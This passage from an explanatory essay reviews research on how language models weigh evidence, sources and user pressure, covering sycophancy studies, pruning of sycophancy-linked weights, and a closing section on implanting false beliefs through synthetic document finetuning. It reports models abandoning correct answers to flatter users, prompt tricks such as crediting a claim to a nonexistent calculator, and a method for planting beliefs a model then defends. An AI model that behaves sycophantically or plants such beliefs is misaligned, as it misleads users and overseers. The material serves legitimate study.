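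To measure *w* on arithmetic, Kawada and Kellis showed a model many wrong answers to the same problem, some of which it had considered much more probable than others. They compared its preference between each wrong answer and the true one before and after the report. The points lay close to a straight line whose slope is the prior weight. This weight was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested on arithmetic, and ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 in word problems, logical constraints and physics. A model's weight can change with the task. Llama-3.3-70B had a weight of 0.64 on arithmetic and 0.17 on logical constraints.

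A worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model gives a rival answer a probability of 0.9, and that a report has an evidence term of 3, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 20. The table shows how probable the reported answer becomes if it and the rival are the only two options:

| Probability of the reported answer beforehand | Weight 1 (Bayes) | Weight 0.65 | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.2 |
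|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 53% | 75% | 86% | 92% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 19% | 57% | 84% |
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 5% | 34% | 76% |
| 0.000001 | 0.002% | 0.3% | 8% | 56% |

In the third row, for example, the logarithm of 0.0001/0.9 is about −9.1. With a weight of 1, adding 3 gives −6.1, a probability of 0.2 per cent. With a weight of 0.4, the −9.1 shrinks to −3.6, and adding 3 gives −0.6, a probability of 34 per cent. Less probable answers are less persuasive at every weight above zero, as Wu and colleagues observed, but a low weight makes all of them far more persuasive than they should be.

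If QT-1 had worked this way, Powell could easily have persuaded it. In the earlier example, the robot gave his story odds of 1 to 1,000, and his report had a likelihood ratio of 100. A prior weight of 0.4 would have reduced the odds against the story from 1,000 to 1 to about 16 to 1, and his report would then have raised its probability to 86 per cent. The robot would have been right for a bad reason. If Powell had told it something with odds of 1 to a million, it would have believed him with a probability of 28 per cent, when Bayes' rule allows only 0.01 per cent.

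Two models can also give the same answer even though one needs much stronger evidence to reach it. If an answer has a prior probability of 0.0001 and its rival has 0.9, a Bayesian needs a likelihood ratio of 9,000 to make them equally probable. A model that gives its prior a weight of 0.4 needs a ratio of only about 38. Both will prefer the initially less probable answer after a report with a ratio of 10,000, so researchers can't distinguish them by that answer alone. They have to vary the strength of the evidence or the prior.

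Kawada and Kellis found evidence terms larger than 3, ranging from 7 to 36, which would correspond to likelihood ratios from about 1,100 to about four million billion. The lower figure could be reasonable for a fairly reliable source, since the term for Laplace's witness to ticket 79 is about 9. No statement from a user or output from an unverified calculator could justify the higher one.

### Is a weight below 1 a mistake?

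One could defend the low weights by arguing that the models had poor priors. The models often got many of the problems wrong, and on 77 to 96 per cent of the problems in one comparison, a model gave its own most common wrong answer a higher probability than the correct answer. An agent that knows it tends to be overconfident has good reason to trust its first opinion less.

But such an agent should discount its opinion before it hears a report, and by the same amount whatever the source. The models did neither. In all nine, the prior weight was lower when the wrong answer came from a tool, such as a calculator (0.00 to 0.44), than when a user gave the same answer (0.30 to 0.85). Gemma-4-E4B kept 60 per cent of its earlier preference, on the logarithmic scale, when the answer came from a user and none of it when the answer came from a tool. A more reliable source should have a larger evidence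 term, but its reliability is no reason to reduce the prior weight.

Another objection is that the models may have just copied a number they had seen. As with the sentences about cures and medication, the probability of a piece of text depends on more than whether it is true. Kawada and Kellis tested this by putting the same number in the same place but attributing it to an unrelated problem. Llama-3.1-8B then gave that number as its answer 33 per cent of the time, down from 86 per cent. Copying therefore seems to explain some of the effect in that model, but most of it depended on presenting the number as an answer to the question. In Qwen, the unrelated number got the larger boost, so the explanation may differ between models.

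The formula is also approximate. It assumes that a report for 137 favors only 137, but in practice some of the extra probability goes to other answers, including the true one. Researchers can measure the prior weight only where they can read a model's probabilities, which companies often don't reveal for their most capable systems. The study used models that were small or medium-sized by the standards of 2026, and artificial problems with known answers. It is unknown how much the weights would differ in the newest commercial models.

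### When a model's own mistakes come back to it

A model is more easily persuaded of a wrong answer if it was already likely to give that answer. Kawada and Kellis sampled each model's answers to find its most common mistake on each problem. They then presented that mistake and other wrong answers of a similar size as outside evidence, and compared how often the model accepted them. Gemma-4-31B, which on average was best at rejecting wrong answers, accepted its own usual mistake 65 per cent of the time and the comparison answers 6 per cent of the time. The two largest Llama models accepted their own mistakes 99 per cent of the time and the comparison answers about 65 per cent of the time.

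This matters when one model checks another. If two models have learned from similar text and tend to make the same mistakes, the wrong answers one receives from the other will often be those it is least likely to reject. A test that uses random errors would therefore make the pair look safer than it is.

The same wrong answer can help one model and harm another, depending on how well each does without it. On problems that a model almost never solved by itself, a wrong answer close to the truth raised its rate of correct answers from 0.4 to 15.6 per cent, presumably because it gave the model a starting point. On problems that a model always solved by itself, a wrong answer close to the truth reduced that rate to 41 per cent. To decide whether a model should consult a source, a developer therefore needs to know how well the model does without the source as well as how often the source is right.

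### Who said it, and how

An agent can reasonably weigh a report by its source, but the models in these studies responded partly to how the prompt described the source. In Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic trials, users were more persuasive when they wrote "my calculator showed" a number than when they wrote "I believe the answer is" that number. The median gap across the nine models was about 18 percentage points. The model had no way to check that a calculator existed, so anyone who can write in the prompt can make a claim more persuasive by attributing it to one. Kawada and Kellis recommend that developers authenticate tools outside the text, for instance with a code that a program verifies and a user cannot forge.

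If Gemini 3 resembles these models, it might have accepted the date from a pasted message merely labelled as search engine results, as well as from its real search tool. Nobody has reported trying this.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) compared how language models respond to the same information presented as fact and as hearsay. Each short scene suggested a conclusion. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. Some prompts introduced the new information with "Here is something else you learned" and others with "Someone said that". The models included small ones such as OLMo-2-7B and recent commercial ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

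In all 15 versions of the formal test, the models' probabilities moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. In 13 of them, hearsay moved the probabilities 2 to 9 points less than stated fact did. The difference was not clear for gpt-oss-120b or a small Qwen model. Discounting hearsay is sensible, but these results can't show whether the models discounted it by the right amount, because the scenes have a correct direction but no correct probability. Hearsay also made several of the models more likely to move their probabilities in the wrong direction. Giving less weight to an anonymous speaker doesn't explain this, because it would only have made the moves in the right direction smaller.

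Jhang also found that models asked for a single probability often give one at or near 0 or 100 per cent. If a model's answer is already 100 per cent, supporting evidence can't raise it, so the researcher can't tell whether the evidence had any effect. An answer of 0 per cent is weak evidence that the model's prior is zero. Asking for five estimates with a weight for each made extreme answers less common in every version, though it usually made the models appear to respond less to new information.

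Wording can express many other degrees of commitment, such as a guess, a rumour or something the speaker saw. Jhang mentions related work by Du and colleagues (2026) that sorts expressions of belief into 17 types and examines whether models follow the context or their own priors. "She suspects" and "she knows" can introduce the same claim, so an experiment that tests only one phrasing can misrepresent how easily a model gives up its prior.

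### Reliable sources and popular ones

A model could distinguish hearsay from fact and still trust the wrong speakers. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give more weight to reliable news outlets. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told each model that a named outlet had given an answer, which was either the correct number or that number multiplied by 2, 3, a half or a third. The 132 outlets varied separately in popularity and reliability, and the reliability scores came from an existing index that combined several sets of expert ratings.

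The outlet's reliability made almost no difference to how far a model moved. When the same model received the same sort of claim from two outlets, it moved further for the more reliable one 51 or 52 per cent of the time; a model that ignored reliability would do so 50 per cent of the time. The correlation between reliability and the size of a model's movement was about 0.03 overall. The correlation with popularity was also very small, at 0.07. Larger and newer models did no better at taking reliability into account.

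The models could partly distinguish reliable outlets from unreliable ones. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate an outlet before answering, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the reliability index. Even with this prompt, how far the models' answers moved had a correlation of only 0.09 with the index, but 0.46 with the models' own ratings, so the ratings affected the answers to some extent once the models had stated them. A developer could therefore get some improvement by making a model rate each source first.

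The result does not seem to depend on the claim being hearsay. Ashkinaze and colleagues also told two of the models that a web search had verified what the outlet said, or presented the claim as a passage the model had retrieved. The models were no better at distinguishing reliable outlets from unreliable ones. This is compatible with Jhang's finding, since a model can give all hearsay slightly less weight, whatever its source.

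Other work suggests that models respond to larger differences between sources. According to Jhang's summary, Schuster and colleagues (2026) found that models prefer institutions to individuals and social media posts when two documents conflict, but that repeating the weaker source's claim can reverse the preference. Models may be able to distinguish a government agency from a stranger's post but not to rank two newspapers. The tests also differ in form, because a model given two conflicting documents has to compare them, while a model given one outlet's claim can adopt or ignore it.

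Ashkinaze and colleagues also tested whether models move further when a claim would bring them closer to the truth. The results were mostly close to chance, and seven of the 13 models did slightly or clearly worse than chance. This seems to conflict with *ClashEval*, where models resisted claims that were far from the truth, but the conflict is at least partly due to the different measures. Wu and colleagues counted how often a model adopted a claim, while Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how far its answer moved. Suppose the true answer is 100 and the model already has it. Adopting a claim of 200 moves its answer by 100, and adopting a claim of 300 moves it by 200. A model that adopts the more extreme claim half as often moves just as far on average for both claims, so its caution has little effect on the second measure.

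This test also penalises a model that has no idea of the answer, because such a model cannot tell which claims would improve its position, so low scores may reflect missing knowledge as well as poor judgement. Newer models did better. GPT-5 had the highest correlation between movement and improvement, at 0.22. When its first answer was correct, it kept that answer against a false claim 92 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for GPT-4o and 53 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's figure is much higher than in *ClashEval*, where it gave up most of its correct answers. A whole document containing a wrong answer may be more persuasive than one sentence about what an outlet said, though the two studies also used different questions.

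### Two reports instead of one

A Bayesian adds the full evidence term from each of two independent reports, and their order doesn't matter. Neither principle holds if a model discounts its existing opinion each time a report arrives, because the second report then reduces the influence of the first as well as that of the original prior. If the existing opinion gets a weight of 0.4 at each update, the original prior's weight is 0.16 after two reports, and the formula implies about 0.06 after three. Even a series of reports containing almost no evidence could therefore remove most of the prior's influence.

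Kawada and Kellis tested the formula's predictions for two reports on arithmetic problems. As predicted, later reports counted for more, and a second report that agreed with the first added less than the first had. However, the sizes of these effects differed from the predictions, and the formula may not hold for long conversations.

The models mostly discounted exact repetitions of a tool's message, as they should. This seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, who found that repeating a passage made it more influential, and Schuster and colleagues, who found that repetition can make a weak source prevail. It is easy to see that a calculator returning the same number twice has provided only one piece of evidence, but this may be harder for the models to detect in repeated prose. The studies used different models as well as different material, so it is too early to say which difference matters.

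### Claims that a model rejects and then uses

Kawada and Kellis also asked the models to judge each claim in a separate conversation, without having to solve the problem. They could then see what happened when a model received, as outside evidence, an answer it had judged wrong.

The clearest results came from a type of logic puzzle in which the solver must make each variable true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. When the models could write out their working, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90 per cent of the faulty solutions, and the other rejected 73 per cent. But when the same faulty solutions appeared as suggestions from a tool or a user, the models gave them as their own answers 93 to 100 per cent of the time, even if they had rejected them in a separate conversation.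 Qwen3-32B, which had rejected all of the faulty solutions, gave all of them as its own answers when they were suggested.

The gap was smaller but still large in physics and molecular biology. Where models checked answers well enough for their verdicts to be informative, they still used between 42 and 99 per cent of the answers they had rejected. The easiest checking task, comparing two strands of DNA letter by letter, was the only one in which correctly rejecting an answer clearly made a model less likely to use it.

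There are two reasons to interpret the puzzle results cautiously. First, the check that let models show their working contained only faulty solutions, so a model that called everything faulty would have got a perfect score. In a separate test on single conditions, most of the models could tell right from wrong. Eleven had balanced accuracies from 67 to 100 per cent, where guessing would give 50, but Llama-3.1-8B scored only 53. Second, the models often had no solution of their own. Ministral-3B could solve only 2.6 per cent of the puzzles unaided, so repeating the suggested solution may have been the easiest way for it to give any answer.

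The models called an answer wrong in one conversation and gave it in another, where they may never have checked it. In the physics and biology tasks, ten of the twelve models typically wrote no more than 33 tokens of working when they had room for 4,096. Gemma-4-31B, the exception, used wrong answers on two kinds of problem 93 per cent of the time when it had to reply briefly, but 21 per cent when it wrote its longest working. Many of these failures might therefore disappear in models that routinely reason at length, though Kawada and Kellis did not test the leading commercial models.

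However, failing to check cannot be the whole explanation. In the arithmetic problems, a model can reject some wrong answers from the last digit alone. Since 4 × 28 + 15 must end in 7, 138 can't be right, although 137 could be. Probes could distinguish answers that passed this check from answers that failed it using the activations of either Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B, and did so more accurately for Llama. When Kawada and Kellis pushed the activations along the direction that marked this distinction, Gemma's decisions changed but Llama's hardly did, so the information in Llama's activations had almost no influence on its answers.

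Believing a claim and acting on it are therefore different ways of accepting it for these models, as for QT-1. A model can judge a claim false when asked and still use it to answer. QT-1's disbelief didn't harm its work during the storm, but the models that rejected a faulty solution and then used it gave answers that were wrong by their own standard.

This result need not conflict with Smolin and Wilder's finding that a single degree of belief usually fits a capable model's answers, because their prompts did not offer the model a ready-made answer to repeat. On the interpretationist view, a model whose judgements and answers disagree this badly has no clear belief about whether the solution works, because no single belief predicts both.

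A developer who wants a model to resist false claims therefore gains little by confirming that it can recognise them. The result of checking a claim has to affect the answer. The most dependable way to ensure this is to have an ordinary program discard any claim that fails the check before the model sees it.

Asking a model afterwards whether it believed a claim may not show whether it did. Kawada and Kellis gave Llama-3.1-8B wrong answers to 60 problems, and it adopted 28 of them. When they replaced its internal state, at the layers where it was settling on an answer, with the state from a run in which it had not adopted the suggestion, it adopted none. When they asked for its opinion before it answered, it called 58 of the 60 suggestions correct, with or without the replacement. When they asked after it had answered, it called 29 correct without the replacement and none with it. These later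 verdicts matched the answers it had just given, so they provided little independent evidence about why it had given them.

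## Persuasion by evidence and surrender to pressure

A model can go wrong in two ways when someone contradicts it. It can accept a false claim on weak grounds, which is credulity, or reject a true claim that has strong support, which is stubbornness. Many of the models in these experiments gave up right answers too easily, which suggests that developers should make models harder to persuade. But anything that makes a model change its answers less often will reduce credulity, whether or not the model's judgement improves.

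Suppose that researchers give three models 100 false claims with weak support and 100 true claims with strong support:

| Model | False claims it adopts | True claims it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 5 |
| B | 10 | 90 |
| C | 10 | 5 |

On a test with only the false claims, B and C would score equally well and A much worse. But B adopts 10 claims of each kind, so its choices don't depend on whether a claim is true or supported. Even A separates true claims from false ones slightly better, since it adopts 95 of the true claims and 80 of the false ones.

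Experimenters usually have to judge a change of answer by whether the new answer is correct, which only approximates whether the change was warranted. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a revision is warranted if the support available at the time was good enough, whether or not the new answer is correct. By this standard, a model reasons well when it accepts a misprint from a reliable textbook, but not when it accepts a stranger's lucky guess.

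### Does a sycophantic model want approval?

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to accept a user's claim more than the evidence warrants. The usual explanation is that developers train assistants on human ratings of their answers. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and programs trained to imitate human raters also tend to favor answers that agree with the user. The training therefore rewards agreement even when the user is wrong.

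Shapira and colleagues propose a different explanation. Models revise their answers in response to all sorts of information in the prompt, which is usually helpful. They become sycophantic about facts when they give too much weight to one piece of that information, the user's opinion.

They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult collection that covers many subjects. In the main tests, they took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence supporting the wrong option that was most plausible according to another model, Llama-3.3-70B. The sentence attributed this answer to the user ("I believe the answer is"), a friend, a professor, a textbook, several experts who agreed, or a lookup tool.

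The models followed the user's opinion more often than a friend's, but they followed experts and reference works far more often than either. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. Most models moved nearly as far when a user reported a tool's answer as when the tool returned it directly. This resembles Kawada and Kellis's finding about users who mention a calculator.

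Adoption also rose with the source's stated accuracy, which was 20, 50 or 90 per cent. Laplace's calculation for numbered tickets shows how large the rise should be. MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options, so if a source's mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 2.25, 9 or 81. A model that had given the suggested option a probability of 5 per cent should then raise it to 11, 32 or 81 per cent. So it should reject the answer from the two less accurate sources and accept it from the most accurate one, even though the answer is wrong in all three cases.

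However, the researchers chose tempting options. If half of a source's mistakes fall on the suggested option, the probabilities become 3, 10 and 49 per cent. The models adjusted to stated accuracy in the right direction, but without their priors for each option we cannot tell whether they adjusted by the right amount.

### An answer that the user will never see

Shapira and colleagues found that a user's false claim moved models' answers by a similar amount whether the models were told that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. If a model agrees with users to win their approval, it should agree less when they cannot see its answer. Both prompts said the score depended only on factual correctness. Separate checks showed that the models had understood who would see the answer and could use this information when it mattered.

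This is good evidence that the models were not working out whom to please on each occasion. It is weaker evidence against the approval explanation as a whole, because training can produce a habit that persists after the reason for it has gone. Both prompts also stated that the user's approval would not affect the model's score, so a model optimizing for its score had equally little reason to flatter the user in either condition.

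### Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and the cost of resistance

Shapira and colleagues then added questions that each model had first answered wrongly, and had the user or a credible source endorse the correct answer. Half of the claims were now true and half were false. These are the percentages that two of the models adopted:

| Model | From the user | From a credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21 | 27 |
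| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78 | 98 |

By the usual standard, Opus 5 is much less sycophantic. These figures combine true and false claims, so they are not error rates, but they do set limits on the errors. If Opus 5 adopted 27 per cent of all the claims from credible sources, it rejected at least 46 per cent of the true ones, so it was often stubborn. Sonnet 5 was often credulous, since it must have adopted at least 56 per cent of the users' false claims even if it adopted every true one. Sonnet 5 did distinguish more sharply between the two kinds of speaker, with a gap of 20 points compared with 6 for Opus 5.

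One could defend Opus 5 because a "professor" in a prompt is usually just a word the user typed, so a cautious model might reasonably trust most of these credible sources no more than the user's own unsupported claim. That defence doesn't apply to answers from a tool the model itself called. Opus 5 might also have been more confident in its first answers, in which case any contradiction would have moved it less.

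Shapira and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy within individual models, so differences in confidence between models can't explain their results. They used two system prompts, which are standing instructions that come before the conversation. One asked the model to avoid being overly agreeable, and the other told it to treat the user's claims as hypotheses. In two small open models, they also adjusted the activations directly. Sycophancy fell, but so did adoption of claims from credible sources, even though the prompts mentioned only the user. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in models that track a user's changing opinions.

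### Removing a thousand weights

Credulity towards users and openness to good sources might fall together because they depend on the same weights. Shapira and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by disabling the weights that contributed most to sycophancy:

1. They collected 512 prompts per model in which the model gave up a correct answer after a user suggested a wrong one or expressed doubt.
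2. They estimated how much less probable the sycophantic answer would become if they set a given weight *w* to zero. The loss, ℓ, is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, so it rises as the answer becomes less probable. The estimated change is

$$\Delta(w) = -w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

3. They spared the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions.
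4. They set the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest scores to zero, about one in ten million of those eligible.

On new questions with the same kinds of pressure, the rate at which Llama gave in fell from 57.4 to 37.5 per cent, and Qwen's rate fell from 51.3 to 29.4 per cent. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect. The models kept most of their other abilities, though Qwen's score on a general knowledge test fell from 67.9 to 64.3.

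The prompts used to select these weights included no experts, textbooks or tools, yet both models also became less responsive to such sources. When Llama was wrong and a reliable source gave the right answer, the source's effect on the log odds fell by 53 per cent, compared with 40 per cent when Llama was right and the source was wrong. For Qwen, the reductions were 25 and 36 per cent. The intervention therefore weakened helpful updating more than harmful updating in Llama, and did the reverse in Qwen.

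Some of this lost responsiveness was excessive to begin with. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a false claim from a reliable source typically multiplied Llama's odds on the suggested answer by about 660. If a source is right nine times in ten on a question with four options, and its mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong answers, its claim should multiply the odds by about 27. The user's unsupported false claim multiplied them by about 270. A better repair would reduce both factors, but the user's much more than the source's.

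Sycophancy and updating on reliable sources depend on only some of the same weights. When Shapira and colleagues repeated their selection with claims from reliable sources instead of users, 30 per cent of the selected weights in Qwen and 39 per cent in Llama were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave overlaps of 70 and 85 per cent, while a selection based on recalling facts gave about 1 per cent. It may therefore be possible to reduce sycophancy somewhat without losing useful updating.

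The approval explanation and the updating explanation can both be true, because the first is about how training shaped the weights and the second is about what the weights now do. Training on human ratings might be why the model gives more weight to a user's word than to a friend's. The updating explanation better explains the results with experts, tools and the private grader, but it covers only sycophancy about facts. Pruning did not consistently reduce excessive praise for users' work or excessive validation of their moral views, and a habit of seeking approval remains a natural explanation for both.

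### Whether reasons persuade

A model can check the reasons a user gives, so a model with good judgement should respond more to sound reasons than to bad ones. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested this on eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, found cases where two models disagreed, and presented one model's answer to the other as a user's objection. In roughly half of the cases the original answer was right and the objection wrong, and in the rest the reverse was true.

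They varied how much of the objecting model's reasoning the user gave, and also tried short, casual objections. In a separate condition, the model saw both answers side by side and had to choose between them, with no user involved. The table shows both errors, averaged over the eight models. The last column is the percentage of wrong answers that the models corrected minus the percentage of right answers that they abandoned:

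| Form of the objection | Abandons a right answer | Fails to correct a wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 45.2% | 33.6% | 21 |
| About half of the reasoning | 34.3% | 48.1% | 18 |
| Answer only, in a formal prompt | 16.4% | 68.3% | 15 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 35.5% | 22 |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 7.1% | 17 |
| Both answers side by side | 31.1% | 44.3% | 25 |

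Wrong objections were almost three times as persuasive with detailed reasoning as with the answer alone. Detailed reasoning also made right objections more persuasive, and the models' judgement improved slightly overall. But the short statement "The answer should be C", which gives no reason, moved the models most. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to its casual, assertive style. Another possible reason is that the formal prompts told the model to take its earlier analysis into account and the casual examples did not. "The answer should be C" could also be read as an instruction or an answer key.

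Whether a model benefits from being persuadable depends on how often the objections are right. If one objection in five were right, "The answer should be C" would lead the model to correct about 19 wrong answers in every 100 exchanges and abandon about 61 correct ones. With the bare answer in a formal prompt, it would correct 6 and abandon 13. A model would do better to be stubborn if most of its users are mistaken, and to give way if most are experts.

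The quality of the reasoning had some effect. Another model scored both arguments in 319 of the disagreements on a 25-point scale. On average, successful objections scored 0.9 points higher than the original argument, and failed ones scored 2.6 points lower. These differences are small compared with the spread of the scores, about 7 points, so many poor arguments must have succeeded.

The pruning study included a clearer case of persuasion by the form of an argument alone. In one set of prompts, the user claimed, for example, "I reasoned that B follows from the key fact in the question", without naming the fact. These prompts contained no argument to assess, so only the claim to have one could have persuaded the models. Llama-3.1-8B gave in to them 90 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for ordinary pushback. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 72 and 38 per cent. The system prompt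 about treating claims as hypotheses reduced Llama's surrender to ordinary pushback from 85 to 47 per cent, but left its surrender to the empty reasons at 90 per cent.

### Stubborn about its own answer, too impressed by criticism

A language model can hold too firmly to its own answer and be too easily swayed by another's in the same exchange. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on Gemma 3 12B. The researchers asked the model which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, and measured its confidence from its token probabilities. They then told it that another language model, which was fictitious and had a stated accuracy, had given the same answer, the opposite answer or an answer they did not reveal. Because a language model remembers only what is in its prompt,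 they could also hide Gemma's first answer from it, which is impossible with people.

With two options, a Bayesian who is 80 per cent confident should switch only if the opposing adviser is right more than 80 per cent of the time. In general, the confidence below which it should switch equals the adviser's accuracy. When it could not see its first answer, Gemma 3 switched at much higher levels of confidence:

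| Stated accuracy of the adviser | A Bayesian switches below | Gemma 3 switched more than half the time below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% confidence | 77% confidence |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question is no better than a coin flip, so the first row shows the model giving up answers for no reason. Across all accuracy levels, opposing advice changed the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. Agreeing advice changed it by 1.10 times the Bayesian amount, which is nearly correct.

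When Gemma could see its first answer, it switched after opposing advice only 39 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer gave Gemma no new information, but raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model. In an easy task about even numbers, Kumaran and colleagues replaced Gemma's first answer with a wrong one, and Gemma changed it about three quarters of the time, so it was not simply copying what it saw. GPT-4o both favoured its first answer and overreacted to opposing advice.

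These two errors can hide each other. When Gemma saw both its first answer and opposing advice, its final confidence was on average only about 9 points too high, because its attachment to the answer offset its overreaction to the advice. A researcher who looked only at the final confidence might have thought the model weighed advice fairly well. Asking the model how sure it is would not necessarily help. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that a model's stated confidence reflects its readiness to commit to an answer, while its token probabilities better track whether the answer is correct.

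Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential to criticism. They doubt that sycophancy is the whole explanation, because a sycophantic model should also overweight advice that agrees with it. The low prior weights that Kawada and Kellis measured could produce the same asymmetry, though Kumaran and colleagues did not test this. Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident and hears from an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule gives 95 per cent if the adviser agrees and 79 per cent if the adviser disagrees. A model with a prior weight of 0.4 that treats the advice as having a likelihood ratio of 9 would reach 96 per cent after agreement, close to the correct figure, but only 21 per cent after disagreement.

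### Refusing an argument one cannot answer

Both kinds of overreaction raise the question of what a model should do when it can find no flaw in an argument against its answer. The blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) defends refusing to be convinced. A friend in business had complained to him that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning that they would not accept a conclusion even when given a valid argument for it. Alexander thought this was a sensible precaution for most people.

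His example is his own reading about ancient history. He found Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote the chronology of the ancient world, entirely convincing. Then he found Velikovsky's critics just as convincing, and the replies to the critics convinced him again. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in this field, and that he should trust the historians regardless of how convincing an argument seemed. His title refers to the psychological term for giving up after repeated failure.

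If skilled advocates can always produce an unanswerable argument for either side, such an argument has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the agent should keep its prior. The models that dropped the claim that the Earth is round once they ran out of rebuttals could have kept it on these grounds.

The ratio also depends on how the argument reached the agent. Suppose an agent finds the flaw in 95 per cent of bad arguments and never rejects a sound one. An argument it cannot fault then has a likelihood ratio of 20. But if an advocate privately tries 50 bad arguments on copies of the agent and presents one that worked, the chance that at least one works is 92 per cent, and the ratio falls to about 1.08. Language models are especially vulnerable to this because a user can restart the conversation repeatedly, each time with no record of the failed attempts.

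The drawback of this policy is that it also makes an agent ignore sound arguments. An agent that gives every argument a likelihood ratio of 1 can never learn anything by argument, including that one of its own beliefs is inconsistent with the others. Alexander accepts this drawback. He is glad that some people keep taking arguments seriously, even though they are more likely to end up with absurd or dangerous beliefs, because they can also discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

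An agent can remain unconvinced by an argument and still update on it, which avoids some of the harm of dismissing it outright. Suppose the agent gives a claim a probability of 10 per cent and catches four out of five bad arguments. An argument it cannot fault has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the probability to 36 per cent, so the agent should still disbelieve the claim. A second, independent argument raises it to 74 per cent. An agent that dismissed both arguments completely would still be at 10 per cent.

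The case for refusal is also strongest in subjects like ancient history, where a layperson can check very little. In arithmetic or programming, an agent can often test each step or run the code, which usually exposes a bad argument. An agent that has checked a proof has no good reason to dismiss it as mere rhetoric.

QT-1 could have used Alexander's reasoning to resist Powell's speech about stars and distant worlds, which it had no means of checking, but not to dismiss the assembly of a robot, which it observed directly. It should have applied the same caution to its own creed, since it had no record yet of how often its arguments turned out to be right.

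## What training can change: single beliefs and the way a model updates

In most of the experiments so far, researchers tried to change a model's mind through its prompt, without changing its weights. A developer can also train the model further. The developer may want to give it one particular belief, as if Powell had adjusted QT-1's brain until the robot accepted that humans had built it. Or the developer may want to improve how the model responds to evidence, so that it accepts well-supported claims and rejects weak ones on any subject.

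### Implanting a belief with 40,000 documents

Synthetic document finetuning is further training on generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared it with two other ways of giving a language model a false belief. They wanted to know whether the model would treat the claim as ordinary knowledge or merely repeat it. They sorted 24 false claims into four grades, roughly from the easiest for a model to accept to the hardest:

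| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Events before the data end | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

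For each claim they wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. They then tried three methods, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B:

- For prompting, another model wrote 20 system prompts that were meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used whichever worked best.
- For mechanistic editing, a program called AlphaEdit altered the weights that link one thing to another, for example to change the best oven temperature for a cake from 350°F to 450°F.
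- For synthetic document finetuning, another model wrote 40,000 textbooks, news articles, academic papers and other documents set in the imagined world. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages, because otherwise the model kept bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

Slocum and colleagues then measured belief depth, which is how far an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. They tested whether the model used the claim in its reasoning, whether it held to the claim when challenged, and whether its activations for the claim resembled those for true statements.

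The tests of reasoning used tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should write that temperature into a smart oven's software, and should allow for faster oven wear when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models and models trained on documents both did this reliably, except with some egregious claims. Mechanistic editing usually changed one isolated association and left the rest of the model's reasoning as it was.

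The prompted models did much worse under challenge, often giving up the claim, while the models trained on documents mostly kept it. The researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Some of the models trained on documents tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the imagined world.

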